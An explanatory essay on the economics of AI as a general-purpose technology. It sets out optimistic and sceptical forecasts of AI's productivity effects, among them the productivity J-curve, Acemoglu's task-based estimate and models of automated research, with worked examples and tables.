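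They also tested whether slow growth in one decade predicts slow growth in the next. In US data from 1948 to 2016, the correlation was 0.09 for output per hour and 0.15 for total factor productivity, both too small to distinguish from zero. This weakens the argument that stagnation must continue, but it does not support the forecast of a recovery. The data also cover fewer than seven decades, so only a very strong pattern would show up.

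Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the gains from two applications of AI. In 2016 about 3.5 million Americans drove for a living, out of 122 million private employees outside farming. If self-driving vehicles let 1.5 million people do the same work, 120 million employees would produce what 122 million had, and output per worker would rise by 1.7%. Over ten years that adds 0.17 percentage points to annual growth. Automating 60% of the work of 2.2 million call-centre staff would add about 0.1 points more. Together the two come to less than a fifth of the gap between 2.8% and 1.3% annual growth. Closing the gap would take many more applications of this size, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect because they regard AI as a general-purpose technology. Their forecast of large gains therefore depends on that claim, which the two examples only illustrate.

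In 2017 the economists credited machine learning with finding the rule that links inputs to outputs, given enough *labelled* examples. That is supervised learning, so theirs was not a case for unsupervised learning, which others at the time expected to bring a revolution.

### The productivity J-curve, worked through

Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the cost of reorganising as an investment in intangible assets, such as new ways of working and newly trained staff. National statistics mostly miss this investment, so they understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later, when the investment raises output. The three economists later named this pattern the productivity J-curve.

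Suppose an insurer has 100 claims employees whose work is worth $100,000 each a year to the company, or $10 million in total. The insurer buys access to an AI system, but it is of little use until someone reorganises the records, designs a new procedure and teaches it to everyone. Ten employees spend two years doing only this, so the value of the claims work falls to $9 million a year.

| Year | Recorded output | Recorded output per employee | Output per employee, counting the redesign |
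|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | $9 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $9 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | $12 million | $120,000 | $120,000 |

The accountants book the ten salaries as an ordinary running cost, so statisticians who use the accounts see the same number of employees producing 10% less. But the ten employees have been developing a procedure, at a cost of $1 million a year in claims left unsettled. If the statisticians valued the procedure at that cost and counted it as investment, output per employee would not have fallen. If the insurer had bought a $1 million machine instead, the machine would have counted as the manufacturer's output and the insurer's investment, and the economy would have shown no dip.

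In year 3 the ten go back to claims, and the new procedure lets everyone settle 20% more. The statistics now overstate productivity growth. They show a jump of a third over year 2 and count the whole gain as productivity because they leave out an asset that cost the insurer $2 million. If a machine at that price would normally earn $300,000 a year, $300,000 of the $2 million gain is the return on an earlier investment and only $1.7 million is a true gain in productivity.

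A steady amount of hidden investment would lower the recorded *level* of output without affecting its growth. Hidden investment has to rise by about 1% of output to take one percentage point off growth for a year, and by about 5% in all to do so for five years running. So the J-curve can explain a long slump only if firms are greatly increasing their spending on reorganisation. Such an increase should show up elsewhere, for instance in the number of people hired to manage it.

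Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the stock market may offer evidence of these hidden assets, since share prices already reflect part of their value. But share prices also rise on false hopes. And if the ten employees had wasted two years on a procedure that never worked, years 1 and 2 of the table would be unchanged. A dip in productivity is consistent with the J-curve, but only the later rise can confirm it.

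### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

A technology's growth path depends on how many further inventions follow from it. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) distinguish three types of technology and name each after an example. They study generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code and includes the large models pretrained on unlabelled data.

The light bulb made work easier in nearly every workplace. Productivity growth rose while firms were installing it and returned to its old rate once everyone had it, leaving output per hour permanently higher. The dynamo, which turns mechanical power into electricity, let factories rearrange their machines, and each rearrangement led to others. Baily and colleagues describe the effect of such a general-purpose technology as a series of overlapping light-bulb effects, renewed by continuing improvement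 in the core technology. The microscope is what economists call an invention of a method of invention, a technology that makes research more productive. By lowering the cost of new ideas, such a technology can raise growth for longer still.

In a hypothetical example of the difference, productivity would grow by 1.5% a year without adoption, and each wave of adoption raises its level by 5% over ten years.

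| Type | Growth, years 1–10 | Growth, years 11–20 | Growth, years 21–30 | Extra output per hour after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light bulb (one wave) | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Dynamo (here, two waves) | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 10% |
| Microscope (new waves keep coming) | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 16% |

The three paths are the same for the first ten years, so even good growth figures from the early years of generative AI can't show which type it is. Baily and colleagues therefore look at the technology's characteristics, and they place it in both of the longer-lasting types.

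They find its continuing improvement the easiest mark of a general-purpose technology to establish. They count only improvements that get more from the same inputs, because getting better results by using more inputs doesn't raise productivity. GPT-3 made fewer errors than GPT-2 largely because OpenAI used far more computing, so most of that improvement doesn't count. Progress was still rapid by this standard. Better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024. Hardware improved as well. A $349 graphics processor did 0.3 trillion calculations a second in 2007, and a $299 one did 15.1 trillion in 2024, so the price of computing fell by 24% a year.

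Baily and colleagues find the evidence for complementary innovation somewhat weaker. They cite chat interfaces, programming assistants, software agents that carry out multi-step tasks, and robots that use the models to interpret their surroundings. Firms had also begun to change how they design products. Designers can set up a system that generates many valid designs instead of drawing each one.

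Of the three criteria for a general-purpose technology, widespread use was the hardest to establish in mid-2025. In a US Census Bureau survey, about 9% of firms used AI to produce goods or services, while 72% of respondents to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey used it in at least one part of their business. The figures differ partly because McKinsey surveyed mostly large companies and counted uses such as marketing. Baily and colleagues concluded that few firms outside the large corporations had adopted generative AI, although many individuals were using it, perhaps without telling their employers. In effect, they classed generative AI as a general-purpose technology because they judged that it met the other two criteria and expected its use to become widespread.

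Baily and colleagues also caution that generative AI may not speed up growth even if it helps a great deal. Machine learning and other information technology have already been contributing to growth at firms such as Amazon and Facebook. If those contributions are now fading, generative AI must replace them before it can raise growth above its recent rate. Firms may also build too much too early. In late 2002, after the telecommunications boom, only about 10% of the long-distance optical fibres in Europe and North America carried any signals. Baily and colleagues still expect a "noteworthy" rise in output per hour, but they give a wide range for its size and speed.

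### Deep learning as a method of invention

In 1925 the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote of the invention of a method of invention, and Zvi Griliches made the idea famous among his fellow economists with his studies of hybrid corn in the 1950s. Plant breeders had discovered a way of crossing inbred lines that gave higher yields. The procedure let them make as many varieties as farmers needed, each adapted to local conditions, and it changed how breeders worked.

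Cockburn and colleagues claim that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, is an invention of this kind. They say such a tool can lower the cost of tasks that researchers already do, or open up problems that they could not study before. Optical lenses did both. They were valuable in spectacles, but telescopes and microscopes mattered more in the end because they let people see things nobody had seen before.

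Being general and being a method of invention are separate properties, and a technology can have one without the other. Cockburn and colleagues give examples of each combination:

- An industrial robot that repeats one movement is neither general nor a method of invention.
- A robot that senses its surroundings and reacts, such as a self-driving car, may become general, but it makes things or moves people and does not help to invent.
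- The software that interprets brain scans gave neuroscientists a new way to do research, but it is of no use outside their field.
- Deep learning may be both, since researchers in almost any field need to classify things and make predictions.

Their main example was Atomwise, a company that used neural networks to predict which molecules would act on a given biological target, so that chemists could choose which ones to test. When they wrote, no drug found this way had reached the market. They called their argument largely speculative and then looked for evidence in scientific publications and patents. After 2009, publications on learning systems shifted markedly towards applications, which suggests that deep learning was spreading to other fields, though it doesn't show that research in those fields had become more productive.

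Cockburn and colleagues themselves also identify a weak point in the claim. Deep learning needs large datasets as well as algorithms, and although the algorithms are mostly public, companies often own the data. A company with the best data in its field has reason to keep them to itself. If it does, its rivals invent less and the makers of the core technology learn less from how people use it, which weakens the loop that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described.

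Baily and colleagues examine generative AI in four parts of research: observing, analysing, communicating and organising. Models can restore blurred images, extract opinions from large amounts of text, draft grant applications, and simulate equipment or patients that researchers would otherwise have to test directly. In a sample of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, physical, life and social scientists accounted for 6.4% of requests, about seven times their share of US employment. Baily and colleagues find a stronger case for generative AI in research than for its adoption by firms.

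Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. Tasks of scientific discovery made up only 0.9% of the requests, so scientists were mostly using the model for other things. The number of AI-related patents rose by half between 2018 and 2019, before most people had heard of generative AI. Such patents mainly record inventions *in* AI, so they are a poor measure of inventions made *with* it. An early version of their paper also cited a study in which AI greatly sped up the discovery of new materials, but they removed the citation after the study author's university questioned the study's truthfulness. In 2025 they were still asking for credible measurements of AI's effect on research, and experiments since then have begun to provide some.

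### Why generality could be a reason to expect slowness

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that AI is a general-purpose technology (GPT), and for that reason he expects its effects to be slow. In Overcoming Bias' *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, he forecasts that AI will take decades to have a big economic impact, meaning one visible in the growth of national output or in the share of people who work. He grants that AI systems are useful, since millions of people pay to use language models.

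Hanson's first reason is that steam, electricity and personal computers all needed decades of reorganisation and complementary investment, and he doesn't see why AI would differ. His second is that enthusiasm is a poor guide. He points to booms in both share prices and excitement about automation that ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expects the present one to end the same way. He joined an earlier wave as an AI researcher in 1984 and now thinks he was gullible.

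The business scholar Andrew McAfee has argued that generative AI's gains will come sooner, because people can reach it over the internet and operate it in ordinary language, without new power lines or new skills. Hanson replies that ease of access and use is only a small part of creating economic value, as many firms have found. In the insurer example, easy access would shorten the day on which the insurer buys the system, but Hanson's concern is the two years that follow.

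Hanson's argument from past booms is the weaker of his two, because it rests on only three completed cycles and the internet did eventually change the economy after the crash of 2000. His argument from reorganisation is stronger, but it depends on people doing the reorganising. Hanson says he need not follow the technical details to see the big picture. That holds as long as people have to work out how to use AI, as they did with electricity, but whether they will have to is partly a technical question.

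Politics could add to the delay. Trajtenberg (2017), who helped create the idea of a general-purpose technology, argued in *AI as the next GPT* that AI could become the next one. He worried most about the workers who would lose out. English weavers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century had little political power, whereas workers today can vote and expect a say. He wants governments to steer invention towards tools that extend what people can do, not to slow the technology down. He thinks such tools could set off a wave of productivity in services, while tools that replace people might only reduce employment. On his view, the size of the gains depends partly on these choices, so an analogy with electricity can't settle it.

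### What would change if machines did the research

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, think that AI could break the historical pattern. Dynamos and microscopes helped inventors but could not replace them, so the number of human inventors always limited progress. Karnofsky believes that developers will more likely than not build AI systems this century that could do everything people now do to advance science and technology. Such systems would have new ideas, including ideas for building more and better systems, which would have further ideas.

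A simple equation shows why this could matter so much. Let A be the stock of useful ideas, which determines how productive the economy is, and R the amount of research effort. Suppose that

new ideas per year = 1% × R × √A

The square root means that existing ideas help researchers find new ones, but less than in proportion. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth = 1% × R / √A

If knowledge (A) and the number of researchers (R) both start at 1, growth is 1% a year. If R stays constant, growth falls as knowledge accumulates, to 0.5% when A reaches 4 and 0.25% when A reaches 16. To keep growth at 1%, society must keep adding researchers. This fits a finding by Nicholas Bloom and other economists, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, that research productivity has been falling in many fields.

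Now suppose that AI does the research and that better technology makes AI researchers proportionally cheaper, so the same budget pays for A times as many. Then R = A, and growth becomes 1% × √A, so each advance speeds up the next. Growth is 2% when A reaches 4 and 4% when A reaches 16.

The result depends on the square root. If existing ideas neither helped nor hindered the search for new ones, √A would drop out of the first equation and automated research would give steady growth of 1%. If new ideas became harder to find as old ones accumulated, growth would slow even if the number of AI researchers grew at the rate assumed here. The decline that Bloom found is consistent with all three cases. The equation also implies that the microscope raises growth only temporarily unless it keeps improving. If it doubles researchers' output once, growth doubles at first, then falls as A rises.

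Automation also has to be complete, or nearly so. Suppose a biology project takes a year: nine months of reading, planning and analysis, and three months of waiting for cells to grow. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the project takes just under four months, and research moves about 3.1 times as fast. If AI does it a hundred times as fast, the gain is 3.9 times. Even an infinitely fast AI could not do better than four, because the cells still need their three months. In general

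greatest possible speed-up = 1 / (share of the time that AI cannot shorten)

If R = 4 in the growth equation, growth jumps from 1% to 4%, then declines as before and is back to 1% by the time A reaches 16. A single step that AI cannot speed up turns what would be endless acceleration into a large but temporary boost, as with the light bulb.

Amodei takes this problem seriously in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay about what AI might achieve if all goes well. He imagines millions of copies of a system more capable than a Nobel laureate, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and asks what would still hold them back. His list includes the speed of cells and animals, missing data, unpredictable chaotic systems, laws and habits, and the limits of physics. He therefore rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in days. He expects biology to advance at least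 ten times faster, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10, but he is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year.

If each research project had to wait for the one before it, AI could speed up research tenfold only if it could shorten steps that take up at least 90% of the time. Amodei replies that many discoveries don't depend on one another, so laboratories could pursue them side by side. An experiment would still take three months, but a hundred could run at once. This removes the limit only if there are enough laboratories, technicians and volunteers, which cost money and take time to assemble. He adds that AI could gradually find ways around the slow steps, for example by replacing animal tests with cell cultures, and so reduce the share of time that it cannot shorten.

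Amodei also offers evidence that ideas, more than experiments, hold biology back. He suggests that perhaps one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of the field's progress, and that the same few people often make them. Scientists knew about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The example supports his point, but he picked it from the successes. A fair test would include promising ideas that experiments disproved, because laboratory work was the slow part of those. Amodei's company also sells the technology, and his forecast starts only when such a system exists.

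Faster discovery would not remove all the delay that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe. Amodei notes that medicine is unusual because doctors generally use a drug once regulators have approved it. In most of the economy, much of the work comes after the discovery. An AI system might design the insurer's new claims procedure in an afternoon, but a hundred employees would still have to learn it, and regulators and customers would have to accept the results. For Hanson's forecast to fail, AI would have to shorten those steps as well.

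## The sceptics' case: smaller effects, slower spread and weak forecasts

Hanson accepts that AI is a general-purpose technology and doubts only that its effects will come soon. Other sceptics doubt that the effects will ever be large, or that anyone can forecast them.

### A gain of less than 1% in ten years

The best-known forecast of small effects comes from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the productivity gain for the whole economy equals the percentage cost saving on a task multiplied by that task's share of output. If bookkeeping made up 2% of the economy and AI cut its cost by a quarter, total factor productivity would rise by about 0.5%.

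Acemoglu needs four numbers, which appear in the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator from a centre that he helps to direct. Tasks that AI could do or speed up account for 20% of output. Firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of these within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of output. On those tasks AI saves 27% of the labour cost, and labour accounts for 53.5% of the value of the work. The gain is therefore

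0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

or 0.66% over the whole ten years. That is about 0.07 percentage points a year. US private businesses raised their total factor productivity by more than that, 0.8%, in 2025 alone.

Acemoglu thinks even this is too high, because the evidence on savings comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Drafting a routine letter is easy, but choosing a treatment for a patient with several illnesses is hard, because the right choice depends on the circumstances and there may be no clear result to learn from. If a quarter of the automated tasks were hard and AI saved only a quarter as much on them, the total would fall to about 0.54%.

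Acemoglu's estimate of the productivity gain has moved very little. In April 2024, Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quoted an upper limit of 0.71% from his first draft. In June 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Acemoglu expected about 0.55%, with firms profitably automating about 5% of tasks. He expected GDP to rise more, by 1% to 1.5%, because firms also invest in more equipment.

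The estimate has held up better than its inputs. The 27% saving is the average of two experiments from 2023, one with people doing writing tasks and the other with call-centre staff. In both, a chat assistant helped a person who stayed in charge, so the figure is weak evidence of what agents that complete a piece of software on their own would save. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, in which a firm often had to pay for a system built for a single task. A large language model spreads its development cost over many tasks, so more of them should be worth automating. The 20% depends heavily on definitions. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same framework but counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities, and finds that 42% of jobs are exposed. Replacing 20% with 42% and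 changing nothing else would give a gain of 1.4%.

Other economists, including Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024), use formulas similar to Acemoglu's and get much larger results. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, presents scenarios instead of a single forecast.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, "substantial" | Korinek and colleagues, "extreme" |
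|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output or tasks that AI affects | 20% | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that which firms automate | 23% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost | 27% | 40% | 36% | 55% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% |
| Gain in total factor productivity | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |
| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

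(Korinek and colleagues measure the fall in cost in logarithms, so multiplying the percentages in their columns gives a slightly lower figure than theirs.)

Aghion and Bunel's result is about ten times Acemoglu's because their three inputs are each larger than his and the differences multiply. Their first input is three times his, their second about twice and their third one and a half times. By September 2026 Aghion put the gain even higher, at about 1.08 percentage points a year for ten years, according to 新浪网's *诺奖得主阿吉翁：AI有望使生产率增速每年提高1.08个百分点* (2026).

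By this formula, a model that does the same tasks better changes Acemoglu's forecast far less than one that reaches more tasks or more firms. If AI did his 4.6% of tasks with no labour at all, the gain would still be only 2.5%. If firms automated all of the 20% of tasks exposed to AI, also with no labour, the gain would be 10.7%, or about one point a year.

Critics object more to what the formula omits. The post *contra acemoglu on ai*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels. Its main example is research. If computing-heavy methods let more fields make advances, productivity growth could double, and a sum of savings on existing tasks would miss the increase. The objection is sound, but it does not show how much the estimate leaves out. Acemoglu agrees that the big gains would come from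 new tasks. He told Lichtenberg that podcasts had greatly expanded the demand for news, and that AI would matter more if it let people offer services they could not offer before. He doubts that the industry is building that kind of AI.

His forecast is hard to confirm but easier to refute. Nobody could distinguish a gain of 0.07 points a year from the ordinary ups and downs of productivity. But if AI were adding a full point a year by the early 2030s, economists should be able to see it, although the unmeasured investment behind the productivity J-curve would hide some of the gain for a time.

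Acemoglu doubts the size of AI's effects rather than its generality. In October 2026 he wrote that current models have "impressive capabilities" and that AI could be very important and transformative, in a debate that the economist Joshua Gans republished as *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026).

### Gordon's special century

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Robert Gordon, an economic historian at Northwestern University, argues that the inventions of 1870 to 1970 changed nearly every part of life in the United States, including food, housing, travel, health and working conditions. In 1870 most families carried their own water and fuel. By 1940 most city homes had electricity, gas, running water, sewer connections and a telephone. A country can make such changes only once. Gordon thinks progress since 1970 has been fast mainly in entertainment, communication and information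 processing, which account for a much smaller share of spending. He estimates that total factor productivity grew by 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970 but by only 0.40% a year from 2004 to 2014.

Gordon illustrated the point by asking readers whether they would rather keep everything invented up to 2002, including laptops and running water, or keep everything invented up to 2012, including smartphones and social media, but give up running water and indoor toilets. Hardly anyone would choose the second option. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets ten years of invention against many decades, during which people built homes and cities around plumbing.

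If AI turns out to be one more improvement in handling information, Gordon's argument applies to it fully, because a technology can be used in every office and still leave most of what households buy unchanged. The reply is that AI may also change the things Gordon lists, since it could drive cars and help find drugs. This answers him only if the cars and drugs reach large numbers of people, which depends on more than the quality of the models.

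### AI as "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most influential argument for slow effects in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see AI as a tool that people and institutions will absorb in the usual way, not as something like a separate species. A normal technology can still be important in their sense, as electricity and the internet are. They expect the large economic effects to take decades.

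They separate progress in AI methods from building useful products and from getting people to adopt them. After a laboratory releases a better model, a supplier may need a year to build it into hospital software, and the hospital may need several more years to decide who checks the results and who is responsible for mistakes. Faster progress in the laboratory shortens only the first stage.

Adoption is slowest where errors are dangerous, and Narayanan and Kapoor give an example from medicine. Epic, a supplier of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied in part on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already knew.

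Acemoglu cites the older case of Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a speech-to-text program that was already 95% accurate in 1997. His July 2026 essay appears in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). Consumers got almost no benefit from the program over the following two decades because of company takeovers, a poor fit with the market and compatibility problems. But the example may instead show that the technology wasn't good enough. At 95% accuracy, a 200-word letter contains about ten wrong words, and many people would rather type. If that is why they waited, better technology would have removed the obstacle.

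The two sides disagree mainly about why firms are slow to adopt AI. If they are slow because AI is not yet reliable enough, rapid progress will speed up adoption, but it will help much less if they are slow because they have to change jobs, contracts and responsibilities. The sepsis tool failed because it was not reliable enough, whereas the insurer in the J-curve example was slow because it had to make those changes.

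In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their view with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, as they launched a research organisation called STABL (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. They reject both the view that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and the view that existing professions and rules should stay as they are.

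Kapoor and colleagues use drug development to explain the difference. An enthusiast says that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic answers that clinical trials take years whatever AI discovers. In their view, the sceptic is right about the obstacle but should also ask whether computer simulation or better regulation could make the trials faster. That would make slow adoption partly a choice. The restatement is therefore more useful as advice than the 2025 essay, but weaker as a forecast, because readers can no longer learn from it how long the delay must last.

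Critics reply that AI differs from earlier technologies in ways that affect how fast it will spread. The newsletter writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if so, that has no bearing on whether the essay is right. Amodei and Karnofsky argue more strongly that an AI system might redesign an office itself, which electricity could not do for a factory. Kapoor and colleagues answer with evidence on what AI agents can do without supervision. The agents have improved quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but much less on open-ended work, and expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote. Reorganising a company is also open-ended work, and its results can't be checked quickly.

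### Dourado's four industries

The economist Eli Dourado argued in early 2023 that rules are the main obstacle in the largest industries. In housing, the main problem is restrictions on what people may build and where. He had once expected the internet to break American estate agents' hold on house sales, but it did not. Energy and transport projects wait for permits and approvals. He also cites a report that clinical trials now cost $500,000 per patient, up from $10,000. At those prices, the cost of a 3,000-patient trial has risen from $30 million to $1.5 billion, and an AI system that designed the drug for free would not reduce that cost.

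Dourado expects AI to transform the production of text, pictures and video. But he puts the media industry at about 2% of world output, so halving all of its costs would give a one-time productivity gain of about 1%. Acemoglu uses the same arithmetic. Dourado also warns that he has misjudged a technology before. When he first saw online video, over a dial-up connection at about one frame a second, he concluded that it would never work. But he believes he would have been right to say that it would never contribute much to economic growth.

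Of the sceptics' arguments, his is the hardest to answer by pointing to better AI, so most replies are about politics and economics. One is that good enough products create pressure to change the rules. If AI found a cure for a common disease, voters would want it quickly. Another is that countries that changed their rules first would gain an advantage, and others might copy them. Both are plausible, but land-use rules have survived decades of pressure from high house prices.

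Another reply is that an unregulated industry could grow until it outweighed the stagnant ones. Suppose an industry accounts for 1% of output and grows by 30% a year while the rest of the economy grows by 2%. After ten years it would account for about 10% of output and add about three points a year to growth. But people usually spend a smaller share of their income on things that become cheap. Computing, for example, has become vastly cheaper without coming to dominate household budgets. The reply works only if people want so much more of what the industry sells that their total spending on it keeps rising.

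New rules could slow the spread of AI further. Acemoglu worries about AI agents that pursue their goals in unauthorised ways, and he wants to confine AI to uses known to be safe. Gans objects that most current uses of AI would not exist under such a policy, because people discovered them by experimenting. Complementary innovations come from the same kind of experimenting, so the choice of rules affects the size of AI's effects as well as their timing.

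### Can anyone forecast this?

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) question forecasts that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across many kinds of task, will transform society. The Georgetown University political scientists studied the debate over these forecasts and conclude that the two sides differ less over technical facts than over beliefs about history. Those who expect a transformation must believe that machines can be intelligent, that past trends are a good guide to the distant future, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Fisher and Severini think this is a heavy burden of proof, and heaviest for those who call the outcome certain.

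The history of such forecasts supports the sceptics. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams concluded from the growth of coal output that technical progress was accelerating by a fixed law. He later predicted that by 2025 at the latest its path would look like "a straight line to infinity". The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a similar argument from computer chips. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing fast and then levelling off, but says that each curve is followed by a steeper one.

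His long-standing critic, the forecaster Theodore Modis, thinks the whole process is a single S-curve. Data from the early part of a curve can't settle this. For the standard S-curve with a ceiling K,

growth rate = r × (1 − x/K)

where x is the present level and r the rate at which it would grow if there were no ceiling. When x is 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than on an endless exponential, and even at 10% of the ceiling it is only a tenth slower. By the time the two curves clearly differ, the forecast is of little use.

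Sceptics' forecasts have the same problem. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72%, but adoption in the United States has since passed 90%. Expert surveys don't easily solve the problem either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used them to argue that human-level AI was likely by mid-century, but about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the organisers had run, and people who attend such conferences probably take the idea of human-level AI more seriously than most.

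Fisher and Severini go too far when they suggest that the questions behind the debate may never be fully answerable. The economic claims require much less change than the transformation they discuss. A hospital can save money with a scan-reading model without knowing whether the model is really intelligent. Acemoglu's forecast covers only ten years, and economists can check it. Fisher and Severini's criticism applies most to forecasts that reach decades ahead and assume that progress will speed up further progress. People who hold the more modest view can also fairly reply that they only consider a transformation likely enough to prepare for, which does not require certainty about history.

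Jeffrey Funk, a retired professor who writes about investment bubbles, thinks the term "general-purpose technology" is harmful. In *The Allure of General Purpose Technologies* (Mind Matters, January 2024), he points out that successful technologies began with one use where they were much better than the alternative. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, electricity lit city streets, and early integrated circuits guided missiles. Once investors call something general-purpose, he argues, they stop asking who needs it first, because everyone is supposed to need it. Venture capital funds have a reason to go along with this. Their managers take a fee of about 2% of the money raised, so a $1 billion fund earns them $20 million whether or not the product sells.

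Funk's examples are a good reason to be careful with the label "general-purpose technology", which people had also attached to blockchains and the metaverse. Field had made a related complaint about economists' use of it. But Funk's claim that generative AI had produced more funny stories than successful uses is now out of date. Programming became the kind of first use he was asking for. Federal Reserve staff reported in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that the companies making AI models had grown extremely fast and accounted for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Large language models also reversed the order he describes, since their makers trained a general system first and customers then found the profitable uses.

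### What would survive fast progress

The economists Moll and Imas (September 2026) say in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that AI's abilities are already exploding and will continue to do so. They still call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years, and consider 4% to 5% more reasonable. Amodei has spoken of 10% to 15%. An economy doubles in about 16 years at 4.5% growth and in about seven at 10%. Even Korinek and colleagues, working for Amodei's company, get double-digit growth only in their extreme scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030.

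Sceptics expect smaller effects because the tasks AI hasn't taken over limit the whole economy, just as steps that can't be shortened limit research. As AI makes some tasks very cheap, most of the remaining cost comes from the others. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, call these other tasks "weak links" and argue that they restrain explosive growth. The argument weakens only as AI takes over the weak links too, not as it improves at the tasks it already does. The weak links include much physical work and anything the law reserves for people.

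Acemoglu's estimate is more open to challenge. If the economy would otherwise have grown by 2% a year, growth of 4.5% would make output about 27% larger after ten years, compared with the 1% to 1.5% that he expects. The two forecasts can't both be right, and fast progress in AI would be evidence against his, since all his inputs except labour's share would rise as AI became cheaper and more capable. Acemoglu could reply that better AI does not by itself make firms change, and Carollo and colleagues found that most firms so far use AI little or not at all. But that argument is about how quickly the effects arrive. If it is what keeps his estimate low, the estimate describes the first ten years and is little guide to how large the effects will eventually be.

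## How past general-purpose technologies were identified

Optimists such as Baily and colleagues and doubters such as Hanson both argue from what earlier general-purpose technologies did. Their arguments depend on how well economists chose those technologies, which they did in hindsight. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg first circulated their paper in 1992, more than a century after the first public power stations opened. By then it was obvious without a test that electricity had spread almost everywhere.

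Identifying a general-purpose technology near its start is much harder. Bekar and colleagues point out that the electronic computer clearly wasn't one in 1950 and clearly was by 1990, but that no single moment in between marks the change. Engineers built computers, and later the internet, for specific purposes, and how widely they came to be used was a surprise. Hydrogen fuel cells had many of the right features but did not become efficient enough to spread. The first formal growth models after Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's avoided this difficulty by assuming that everyone recognises a general-purpose technology on arrival and can predict its value over its whole life.

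### Twenty-four technologies or three

The best-known list of general-purpose technologies is in the 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, by Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar. It runs from the beginning of farming to the present.

| Period | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Before 1000 BC | Domestication of plants, domestication of animals, smelting of ore, the wheel, writing, bronze, iron |
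| Early Middle Ages | The water wheel |
| 15th and 16th centuries | The three-masted sailing ship, printing |
| Late 18th and 19th centuries | The steam engine, the factory system, the railway, the iron steamship, the internal combustion engine, electricity |
| 20th century | The motor vehicle, the aeroplane, mass production, the computer, lean production, the internet, biotechnology |
| 21st century | Nanotechnology |

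Three of the 24 technologies are ways of organising work: the factory system, mass production and lean production (the low-stock manufacturing method that Japanese car makers developed). Only the last entry, nanotechnology, was a forecast.

Other economists accept only two or three general-purpose technologies since the industrial revolution: steam, electricity and, though this is more disputed, information technology. Nathan Rosenberg and Trajtenberg reserved the phrase "epochal innovations" for this small group. In an earlier paper, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg had accepted a handful in every period.

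The choice of list changes what a forecast of "the next general-purpose technology" means. The long list has thirteen entries dating from between the late eighteenth century and the end of the twentieth, or about one every 17 years, while the short list has three, or about one every 75 years. Another addition to the long list, which includes lean production as well as electricity, would be unremarkable. People who compare AI with electricity usually have the short list in mind, but the evidence they give, that many industries use AI and that it keeps improving, often supports a place on the long list.

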